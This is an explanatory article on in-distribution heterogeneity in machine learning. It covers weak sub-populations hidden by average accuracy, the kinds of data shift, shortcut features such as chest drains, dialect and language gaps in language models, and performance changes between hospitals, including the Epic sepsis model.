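# In-distribution heterogeneity: sub-population gaps, site differences and drift that out-of-distribution detectors miss

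## What "in-distribution" means and how an average hides weak regions

A predictive model learns from past cases, each pairing an input (a patient's record, a photograph) with an outcome (a diagnosis, the name of the object in the picture). Its developers usually assume that the training cases and later cases all come from one probability distribution, called the training distribution. Even when every new input is of a kind this distribution could have produced, the model can be much more reliable on some inputs than on others. This problem is called in-distribution heterogeneity, and a part of the input space where the model's error is well above its average is called a weak region.

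The phrase "in-distribution heterogeneity" comes from *Data-SUITE*, a paper on tabular data by Seedat, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), who described the problem as understudied. They proposed flagging doubtful cases by checking each of their features against a predicted interval. They named three sources of heterogeneity: distinct sub-populations, biased data and change over time. Their experiments used one dataset for each source. A model trained on American prostate cancer patients was used to predict deaths among British ones, a model of personal income used data with a known gender bias, and a model of electricity prices trained on data from 1996 was tested on data from 1997 and 1998.

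### Possible in training, common in training

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, formally define it as the set of inputs for which every surrounding neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. Density measures how concentrated probability is around an input, and so how often similar inputs occur. Two inputs can both be in the support even if one is a thousand times rarer than the other, and a training set of ordinary size may then contain many examples near the common one and none near the rare one.

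In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe a traffic-sign detector for cars on the European market. Its makers didn't plan for Chinese signs, but the car is supposed to handle a rare European sign, which the detector may never have learned because it appears in only a few training images. They count the rare sign as out-of-distribution relative to the model, even though it lies within the system's intended domain. The sign is in-distribution but uncommon if the test is whether it falls within the distribution's support.

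"In-distribution" has no single definition. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on text, defines a sequence as out-of-distribution if its density falls below a chosen threshold. This is reasonable because a normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so its support excludes nothing. A normal curve for human body temperature, for example, allows 60 °C. But a high enough threshold makes every rare patient an outlier by definition.

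A stricter definition applies to whole datasets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) classes test data as in-distribution only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is exactly that of the training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents and then used on new ones. Under this definition, a clinic with somewhat older patients is already out-of-distribution, even if each of those patients could have appeared in the training data. The definition based on single inputs and support is the useful one for weak regions, because it allows for a model failing on a case that looks familiar.

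An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector also works on single inputs. It scores how unlike the training data an input is and compares the score with a threshold. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), an input is "out" if its score is above the threshold and "in" otherwise. *AP-OOD* does the same for text, with the scale reversed. The detector doesn't use the true outcome, and ideally its answer doesn't depend on the quality of the model either. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that the perfect detector depends only on the task and the training data, so replacing a good model with a poor one would not change any of its answers. The rationale for OOD detection is that models do well on inputs similar to their training data and badly on the rest, but in a weak region a model does badly even on similar inputs.

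### The arithmetic of the average

Developers usually report a model's performance as one number, its average accuracy or error over a set of test cases. Suppose the cases fall into K sub-populations, where sub-population k has share $\pi_k$ and the model's error within it is $R_k$. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, write the average error as

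$$R = \pi_1 R_1 + \pi_2 R_2 + \dots + \pi_K R_K,$$

that is, each sub-population's share times its error, added up. If the shares change and each sub-population stays the same inside, the same sum with the new shares gives the new average.

Suppose 95% of cases belong to a group where the model is right 98% of the time, and the other 5% to a group where it is right 78% of the time. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 931 of the 950 in the large group right and 39 of the 50 in the small one, for an overall accuracy of 97%. But 11 of its 30 errors are in the small group, where the error rate is 22%, eleven times the 2% rate in the large group. If the model got every case in the small group wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 93%.

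If the same model is then used where the two groups are equally common, it gets 490 of 500 cases right in one group and 390 of 500 in the other, for an accuracy of 88%. Its error has quadrupled, from 3% to 12%, because the groups' shares of the cases changed. The model is exactly as accurate on each group as before, and the support is unchanged, since every case is of a kind that the training data contained.

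Kim and colleagues show that, with two groups, the change in average error equals the change in the second group's share times the gap between the two error rates. Here that is 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09, the nine-point drop from 97% to 88%. With more groups, the average can move by at most the total share that shifts between groups times the gap between the best and worst groups. If a model has equal error in every group, changing the mix of these groups does not change its average. The average can also improve when the mix shifts towards easy cases, so a better score at a second hospital may be due more to its patients than to the model.

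Measured gaps can be far wider than twenty points. Kim and colleagues ran a simulation with TabPFN, a model pretrained on synthetic tables that predicts labels for new rows using labelled rows supplied in the same input. Two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups each made up 5%, but all four were equally common at test time. Mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, and accuracy in the worst group was about 31%. If both minority groups were near 31%, accuracy in the majority groups must have been close to 100%, and overall accuracy on the original mixture would have been about 93%.

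Most training procedures minimise an average too. Tamang and colleagues describe the standard method, which picks the model with the lowest mean loss over the training cases. Each case counts equally, so a group's weight in training is its share of the data. Liu and Cui (2025) argue in their survey, *Data Heterogeneity Modeling for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that this leads models to overemphasise patterns of the dominant groups.

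An alternative is to report the worst-group error, which is the error on the sub-population where the model does worst. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training for robustness across groups, claims that performance on the weakest group determines whether a deployed predictor is usable. That is about right for a sepsis alarm but too strong for a film recommender.

### Three ways for the data to change

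A change in group shares is one kind of shift among several. The usual classification starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

Each kind of shift changes one factor in a pair and leaves the other unchanged. For example, an app might use a person's age and symptoms to estimate whether they have influenza.

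- **Covariate shift** changes how often different inputs occur, while the relation of outcome to input stays the same. The app learned from students and retirees start to use it. A seventy-year-old with a fever and a cough is as likely to have influenza as such a person ever was; the app just meets more of them.
- **Outcome shift** changes the relation itself, so that the same input now has different outcome probabilities. Another virus with the same symptoms begins to circulate, and a fever with a cough points to influenza less often than it used to. Much of the literature calls this concept shift, or concept drift when it happens over time.
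- **Prevalence shift**, also called label shift, changes how common the outcome is, while the outcome looks the same when it occurs. Winter comes and more users have influenza, with the symptoms influenza has always had.

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives medical counterparts: a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones, a revised treatment protocol that changes outcomes for patients with the same record, and two hospitals with different rates of a disease that presents identically in both. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, suggests that outcome shift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, because a supervised model is trained to estimate the relation between input and outcome.

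The categories overlap more than the factors suggest. Suppose that 90% of people with influenza report a fever with a cough, and 10% of people without it do. If the share of users with influenza rises from 5% to 30%, the probability that a user with these symptoms has influenza rises from 32% to 79%, and the share of users with these symptoms rises from 14% to 34%. This is a prevalence shift, because the symptom rates among people with and without influenza have not changed. A prevalence shift therefore normally brings an outcome shift and a covariate shift with it. Butler and colleagues say that joint shifts, in which several components change at once, are more common than not in healthcare.

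Group shares raise a similar complication. A change in the shares is a covariate shift if the input reveals which group a case belongs to, but often the input doesn't reveal this. Imagine two groups of patients with identical records. One group has a 10% risk of some complication, and the other has a 50% risk because of something nobody recorded. If the first group makes up 95% of these patients, their average risk is 12%. If the groups are equal in size, it is 30%. Neither group's risk has changed, but anyone who sees only the records faces an outcome shift. Butler and colleagues call the general case confounder shift. A hidden variable that influences both inputs and outcomes becomes more or less common, which changes the visible relation between them even though every underlying mechanism stays the same.

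Chen and Xia show that outside the training support, there is no definite answer to whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, because the training distribution does not fix any outcome probabilities there. They get round this by matching new inputs to nearby training inputs and comparing outcomes across the pairs. Outcome shift in the ordinary sense can therefore only happen to inputs that were possible under the training distribution. This makes it an in-distribution problem in the sense of support, but an out-of-distribution one in the sense of Tamang and colleagues.

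### Which groups?

The sum of shares times errors gives the average error for any division of the cases, whether by age band, scanner or month of birth, so it can't be used to choose between divisions. Statisticians have studied this problem for longer than machine learning researchers have, and they define heterogeneity more broadly. In their review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify four things before calling data heterogeneous: the unit that may differ (a person, a site, a point in time), the component that varies (the distribution of inputs, an association, a treatment effect, a way of measuring), the structure of the variation (such as a few discrete types or a smooth gradient), and the target (the quantity to be estimated or predicted).

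Their example of four hospitals shows why the component has to be named. Patients at A and C are sicker than those at B and D. Doctors at A and D have adopted a new treatment more readily than those at B and C. The relation between input and outcome might be the same at A and B but different at C and D. Each hospital also has its own mix of frail and robust patients. If someone moves a model from A to C and compares only severity, the patients will look familiar, but the model may fail because the relation between input and outcome has changed. Moving it from A to B would change the severity of the patients but not that relation.

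Some differences between groups do not matter for prediction. Bi and colleagues note that a cluster can have distinct inputs and still be useless for a decision. Liu and Cui describe a measure, predictive heterogeneity, that is meant to pick out the differences that do matter. It is how much better a given class of models could predict the outcome if they were also given each case's sub-population, using whichever permitted division of the data yields the largest gain. Varied data can still score zero if no division improves those models' predictions.

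Searching for the subgroups that matter can mislead. Performance in small groups is hard to estimate, and apparent subgroups can easily arise by chance. Bi and colleagues observe that a clustering algorithm divides a population into groups even when the population is homogeneous.

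## How a sub-population becomes a weak region

A performance gap between groups that isn't due to chance variation in small samples usually has one or more of five causes. The group may have too few training examples, poorer labels or subtler signs of the outcome. It may need a different prediction rule from other groups, or the model may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the outcome. More data of the same kind helps with the first cause but often does nothing for the others.

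*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) sorts these causes by splitting a group's error into variance, bias and noise, any of which can differ between groups. Variance is the part that depends on which training cases the developers happened to collect. Bias is the part that remains because the chosen type of model can't fit the group well. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the inputs leave the outcome uncertain.

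### Too few examples

Suppose developers estimate the risk of a complication from 1,000 patients, 950 in one group and 50 in another, and the true risk is 20% in both. The estimate's standard error (its typical chance error) is 1.3 percentage points in the large group and 5.7 in the small one. With ten times as many patients, both figures fall by about two-thirds. The gap between the groups is one of variance, and the natural remedy is to collect more samples from the small group.

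Rarity does less harm if both groups follow the same rule, because the model can then learn it from the large group. Medical images show how rarity mixes with other causes. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the name hidden stratification to unrecognised subsets of cases within a labelled class. One of their examples was a neural network that looked for hip fractures on pelvic X-rays. Its AUC was 0.994. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

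A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance. The network's sensitivity (the share of fractures it detected) was 0.981 overall, but 0.911 for cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 0.900 for subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but roughly seven of the twelve misses. Rarity probably doesn't fully explain this, because subtrochanteric fractures, lower down the bone, were rarer still at 5% and sensitivity for them was 0.957, though with only 29 cases that is about one miss.

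### One rule for groups that need two

More data doesn't help if groups need different rules and the model can't tell the groups apart. For example, a model might have one input, x, which is spread evenly between −2 and 2 in each of two groups. In the large group, which has 95% of the cases, a case is positive if x is above 0. In the small group, a case is positive only if x is above 1. The group is not an input, so the developers have to choose a single threshold t for everyone, and the model predicts "positive" when x is above t.

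With t between 0 and 1, the model misses the large group's positives between 0 and t, and raises false alarms on the small group's negatives between t and 1. Each range contains a share of its group equal to its length divided by 4, so the overall error is

$$0.95\cdot\frac{t}{4} + 0.05\cdot\frac{1-t}{4} = 0.0125 + 0.225\,t.$$

Thresholds below 0 or above 1 only add errors, so the best choice is t = 0. The model then makes no mistakes in the large group and gets 25% of the small group wrong, for an overall error of 1.25%.

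A million more cases would only fix the threshold more firmly at 0. A more flexible model would do no better, because any function of the input gives both groups the same answer for the same input, and between 0 and 1 the answer "positive" is right 95% of the time. A model that reported probabilities would give 95% for these inputs, which is correct for the mixture, but the true figure is 100% in the large group and 0% in the small one. The small group's inputs don't look unusual either, because every value that occurs in that group occurs nineteen times as often in the large one.

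Changing the mix of groups does not eliminate the error. If the groups were equally large, every threshold from 0 to 1 would give an average error of 12.5%. With the original mix, a threshold of 0.5 gives both groups a 12.5% error, ten times the lowest overall error a single threshold can achieve. Adding group membership as an input brings the error to zero.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best model for the whole population is sure to be the best for each group if the group adds no information about the outcome beyond what the inputs provide. This condition holds when the groups differ only by covariate shift, but fails under outcome shift, as in the threshold example. It also fails under what they call presentation shift, where the outcome is equally common in both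 groups but appears differently in the inputs, as when an illness causes different symptoms in men and women.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* would class the small group's 25% as bias if the developers know the group and have left it out of the model's inputs, and as noise if nobody recorded the group. Missing records are a real risk in medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, point out that hospitals' imaging systems may lack patients' demographics, reliable scanner details or any rating of image quality. Without that information, nobody can calculate the error by group or give the group to the model.

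### Poorer labels and subtler signs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found signs of a labelling problem in MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". When a radiologist reviewed the images, 92% of those with fractures had the label "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease did. The researchers suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative disease. A shortage of examples can't explain this ranking, because degenerative disease was the most common of the three findings, at 43%, and hardware the least common, at 11%. The signs of degenerative disease are also subtle, so the low AUC may be due to that, the poor labels or both.

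Bad labels distort evaluation as well as training. If the labels record only 60% of a group's disease cases, a model that reproduces them exactly misses the other 40% but still scores 100% on test cases labeled the same way.

Even with perfect labels, the inputs may predict the outcome less well in one group than in another. Suppose every patient has either a 5% or a 40% risk of a complication, and the inputs identify which. The most accurate prediction is still "no complication" for everyone, because both risks are below 50%. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second have the higher risk, the error is 8.5% in the first group and 22.5% in the second. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* proves that, without further information, a model can remove an error gap caused by such noise only by adding bias or variance, which makes its predictions worse than they could be.

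The same measurement error can also affect groups differently, as *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows for linear regression. Noise in an input flattens the fitted line, which pulls predictions towards the population mean and biases them most for groups far from that mean. Suppose a model estimates a quantity from a noisy reading of it, and the quantity averages 10 in a group that makes up 90% of people and 20 in the rest, so the overall mean is 11. If the noise halves the slope, the average prediction is 10.5 for the large group, which is 0.5 too high, and 15.5 for the small group, which is 4.5 too low.

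A gap in error rates therefore does not prove that a model is defective. Pfohl and colleagues argue that models which predict as well as possible for every group will generally not perform equally well across groups. Their argument is relevant to the gaps reported in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a large study of chest X-rays by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025). The study tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with clinical reports instead of disease labels. On three conditions in a set of 666 test images, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more accurate, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. In a larger American dataset, it more often classified sick patients as healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. In Spanish data, for 45 of 48 findings, the rate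 of missed findings differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

Some of this gap may come from using one threshold for groups with different rates of disease. Younger patients are ill less often, so even a good model gives them lower scores, and therefore misses more of their disease but raises fewer false alarms. Yang and colleagues found this inverse pattern across groups. The comparison with radiologists is better evidence of a real weakness, because radiologists showed smaller gaps on the same images.

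### A feature that only accompanies the outcome

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain, then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Even a simple clustering of the model's internal features partly separated cases with a drain from those without.

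Untreated cases matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and finding it is the main reason to have the model. An alert adds little for a patient with a drain, who has already been diagnosed and is being treated. But treated cases dominate the test set, so the figure of 0.87 mostly reflects performance on patients who no longer need the diagnosis. Most chest X-rays show no drain, so its absence does not make an untreated case look unusual.

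Using the drain as evidence is statistically sound within the training data. Suppose 75% of X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain, and 75% of those without a pneumothorax show no drain. Seeing a drain then triples the odds of a pneumothorax, and seeing none divides them by three. The odds for two patients whose lungs look identical can therefore differ by a factor of nine.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets with these proportions. A standard image network had an AUC of 0.995 on test cases where drain and disease went together, and 0.226 where they didn't. The second figure is worse than guessing (0.5), because the network usually ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above one with an untreated pneumothorax. Two large pretrained medical image models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, scored 0.89 and 0.90 on the matched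 cases, but 0.57 and 0.64 on the mismatched ones. Because the researchers chose the proportions and tested on only 100 images, these results are better evidence of how strong such reliance can be than of how common it is.

This reliance can be reduced. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, developed a pneumothorax classifier. To correct the reliance, the agent needed clinicians who already knew about the drains. Once it had their knowledge, the classifier's reliance on drains, measured by a partial correlation, fell from 0.53 to 0.07, and its AUC on drain-free X-rays improved in every cohort.

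*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares four models that take an image and a question as input, using 6,048 items from ChestX-ray14. Two of them, from the Qwen and HuatuoGPT families, identified none of the 432 pneumothorax cases.

### Four types of sub-population shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, sort these problems by what is skewed in the training data. They describe each input by its core features, which bear on the label in the same way everywhere, and by an attribute a, such as a drain, which need not. The probability of a label y is then a product of three factors:

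$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which is assumed to be stable. The second depends on how attributes correlate with labels, and the third on how common each label is. Skewed training data can distort either the second or the third factor, which gives four basic types of shift.

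| Type | What is skewed in training | Example with chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute accompanies a label more often than it will in use | Most images with a pneumothorax show a drain |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is much rarer than another | Few images come from portable scanners |
| Class imbalance | One label is much rarer than another | Few images show a pneumothorax |
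| Attribute generalization | An attribute value never occurs | No images come from children |

The first three types can arise entirely within the support of the training distribution. In attribute generalization, the attribute is absent from training, so the case falls outside the support and an out-of-distribution detector could flag it.

Real datasets often have more than one of these types. Of the 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, seven had attribute imbalance, seven had class imbalance, four had spurious correlations, and three had attributes that were missing from the training data. Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, has the first three types. Its smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

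The same framework includes measures from 0 to 1 for the three in-support types, which Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, restate:

$$\Delta_{\text{class}} = 1 - \frac{H(Y)}{\log |\mathcal{Y}|}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{attribute}} = 1 - \frac{H(A)}{\log |\mathcal{A}|}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{2\,I(Y;A)}{H(Y)+H(A)}.$$

H is entropy, which is highest when all values are equally common, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The bars denote the number of possible values. For the two-threshold example, the measures are about 0.00, 0.71 and 0.01, so it looks like simple attribute imbalance. Making the groups equal in size would reduce the 0.71 to zero, but the best threshold would still misclassify an eighth of the cases. The classification has no type for groups that follow different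 rules, because it assumes that the core features mean the same thing in every group.

### Dialects and languages

Researchers usually test a language model on dialects by rewording a question so that the right answer stays the same. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used software to apply the grammar of six varieties of English to three multiple-choice tests. With the questions in Singaporean English, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 84.6% on BoolQ, a set of real Google queries, and from 71.5% to 68.7% on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

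They also report losses of up to about 20 points, but only on questions the model first answered correctly in standard English. Accuracy on those questions starts at 100% and can only fall, and almost any rewording would lower it a little. A more useful finding is that a few constructions cause much of the loss. Three of them, including "y'all", each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where they applied.

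Newer models still lose accuracy when requests are worded in a different variety of English. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested email assistants on the same requests in four varieties. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 92.8% of questions about an email archive correctly in the original wording, and its accuracy fell by between 2.6 points (Singaporean English) and 3.9 points (Indian English) when the wording changed. When the assistant had to carry out tasks with software tools, Indian English lowered the success rate by 14.7 points from 52.7%, while Black South African English made no difference. Across the four varieties, accuracy on the archive questions fell by 3.0 points, but the search step found the right email only 0.9 points less often, so most of the loss arose after the model already had the email.

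Both studies relied on rule-based rewriting, which may not match how people actually write. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used 100 excerpts from real conversations instead. Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on was the best at recognising features of the dialect but used the fewest of them when continuing the conversations. This suggests recognising a dialect and responding in it are separate abilities, but the comparison doesn't measure whether speakers get worse answers.

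There is evidence that language models give worse answers to less fluent writers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of about 174,000 real requests for writing help, varying their fluency. The 34 open-weight models they tested didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality. Answers to the least fluent prompts were substantially worse than answers to the most fluent ones.

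Gaps between languages can be much larger. *HealMed* (2026) tests 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with two experts checking every translation. On the tasks with fixed answers, average accuracy was lower than in English by 2.1 to 3.8 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, 15.4 points in Swahili and 28.9 points in Zulu. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, had almost the same overall accuracy (65.0% and 65.3%), but the gap between languages with more and less digital text was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 for Gemma. For the five proprietary models, it was between 1.9 and 5.5 points.

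A low score in another language can mean that the model reads the language poorly or that it lacks the relevant knowledge. To isolate reading, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) changed only the language of a passage and kept the answers in English. Scores were about 17% lower than with the English passage. This probably overstates the problem, because the score counts words shared with an English reference answer, and a model can copy those words from an English passage. Even Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text, scored 0.061 below English. The average gap across the 16 other languages was only 0.016 larger, though it tended to be wider for languages with fewer resources.

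*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) also tests knowledge, using over 220,000 questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams, with English translations added. Four leading proprietary models did better in the original languages than in English. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 79.7% against 71.2%, though machine translation errors may explain part of the difference. Reading the language therefore doesn't seem to be these models' main obstacle. But they were 14.5 points less accurate on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented facts about particular regions. On 13.6% of the questions about specific regions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either the original language or English. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of such questions. The cause looks like a shortage of training examples,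 which a larger model trained on the same text would still lack.

Easy tests can miss a language gap. On the algorithmic tasks of *XLGoBench* (2026), models scored near 100% in every language at low difficulty. Gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty and were widest in Tamil and Telugu.

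## Why the same model performs differently at another site

Two hospitals can differ in their patients, their equipment, what they record, how they define a disease and how common it is. Any of these differences can change a model's error rate. Most leave each patient's record looking ordinary, so the model fails on inputs inside the support of its training distribution. However, an unfamiliar scanner or tissue stain can move inputs outside it.

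### What differs between sites

The mix of patients, or case mix, is the easiest difference to see. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) compares hospitals in eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. One hospital tends to have younger patients and more African American patients, another has more white patients of typical age, and a third has older patients. If a model were trained at one of these hospitals, most patients at the others would be of kinds already in its training data, but in different proportions.

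Differences in equipment between sites change the model's input. Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, became a standard test of this problem. The slides differ in colour because laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners. Researchers usually train a tumour detector on slides from some of the hospitals and test it on the others, where early networks were much less accurate. A stain that no training hospital used may lie outside the support of the training distribution, in which case an out-of-distribution detector could flag it. But if one training hospital used that stain, slides with it are in-distribution, even if the training data included only a few.

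Training on several sites widens the range of inputs a model has seen, but the model may then use the site itself to predict the label. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from American hospitals. The networks often did worse at hospitals that had supplied no training images, and a network could identify almost without error which hospital system an image came from. That is a problem when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images from each of two hospitals, with pneumonia in 30% of the first hospital's images and 1% of the second's. A model that uses only the hospital, scoring every image from the first above every image from the second, has an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled data but 0.5 within each hospital.

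Differences in how hospitals extract data from their records are harder to spot. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who can't pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. A statistical test for such subgroups identified one input, the number of emergency department visits, as a likely source of the problem. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a subgroup in which changes in the inputs significantly reduced accuracy. A value such as three visits is ordinary at both hospitals, so checking records one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

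Hospitals may also treat patients differently, which gives patients with identical records different risks.

| Difference | What changes | Inside the support of multi-site training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | How often each kind of patient occurs | Usually, if some training site treats such patients |
| Scanner, stain or laboratory method | The input that the same patient produces | Only if a training site used something similar |
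| Recording habits | What a recorded value means | Usually, because the values look ordinary |
| Prevalence | How common the outcome is | Usually, because the same kinds of case occur |
| Definition of the outcome | Which cases count as positive | Yes, because the inputs stay the same |
| Treatment | What happens to patients with the same record | Yes, unless a new treatment appears among the inputs |

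### Splitting a change in performance into parts

Call the place where the developers trained the model site 0 and the new place site 1. Let $Z_d(x)$ be the model's expected loss on cases with input x at site d. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, this is simply the error rate among such cases. The change in average loss between the sites, as Singh and colleagues write it, is

$$E_1[\text{loss}] - E_0[\text{loss}] = \big(E_1[Z_0] - E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1 - Z_0].$$

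The first term is the covariate part. It keeps the old site's error rate for each kind of case and changes only how common each kind is, so it is positive when the new site has more of the cases that were already difficult. The second term is the outcome part. It is the increase in error rate for each kind of case from the old site to the new one, averaged over the new site's mix of cases.

Suppose 80% of patients at the old site are simple cases with a 5% error rate, and 20% are complex cases with a 20% error rate. The average error is 8%. At the new site the two kinds are equally common and the error rate for complex cases is 30%, so the average is 17.5%. With the new mix and the old error rates, the average would have been 12.5%. The covariate part of the increase is therefore 4.5 points and the outcome part is 5 points.

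These figures depend on the order of the steps. If the error rates change first, with the old mix of patients, they add 2 points, and the change in mix then adds 7.5. The total is 9.5 points either way, but the share due to outcome shift is about a fifth in this order and about half in the other.

The two parts can also have opposite signs and cancel out, as can changes in different subgroups. Singh and colleagues imagine a readmission model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. Few clinicians would worry about a two-point drop, but the model could be much less accurate for some group of patients.

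There is a further difficulty if the new site has patients of a kind that the old site never had, because $Z_0(x)$ is then undefined for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing error rates only on inputs that both sites share. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input at the old and new sites, they weight it in proportion to

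$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large only when both densities are. To estimate these weights, they train a classifier to tell the two sites' cases apart, and the cases it can't place with confidence count as shared.

Their version splits the change in loss into three parts. The first comes from moving from the old site's inputs to the shared inputs, the second from the change in outcomes on those shared inputs, and the third from moving from the shared inputs to the new site's inputs. For the simple and complex patients above, the second part is 3.2 points, which is between the two earlier answers. The third part covers both inputs that were rare in training and inputs that never occurred there, so a large value does not show whether the problem is inside or outside the support.

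All of these methods count unrecorded differences between patients as outcome shift, even where a doctor would call them differences in case mix.

### What prevalence does to an alert

Suppose a disease test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so it comes back negative for 90% of people without the disease. Its positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct.

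At a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, the test detects 160 of the 200 ill patients in every 1,000 and raises false alarms for 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Of its 240 alerts, 160 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 67%. At a hospital where 2% have the disease, the test detects 16 of the 20 ill patients in every 1,000 and raises false alarms for 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so the positive predictive value is 14%.

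Six out of seven alerts at the second hospital are false, although the test detects the same share of ill patients and clears the same share of healthy ones as at the first. Its overall accuracy is slightly higher at the second hospital, at 89.8% compared with 88%.

This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the test moves. In practice both can change too.

### The Epic sepsis model

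Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In the company's own studies at three sites, the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83.

External tests were less favourable. The best known, which Andrew Wong and others published in 2021, found an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs across external studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*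 combines three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and reports a pooled AUC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index is 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation between results. But with a cohort that large, even modest differences between hospitals would produce a high index.

Part of the reason may be that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score partly depended on how quickly local doctors acted. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner et al., 2024) cites earlier evidence that the model does worse where sepsis, cancer and other comorbidities are more common.

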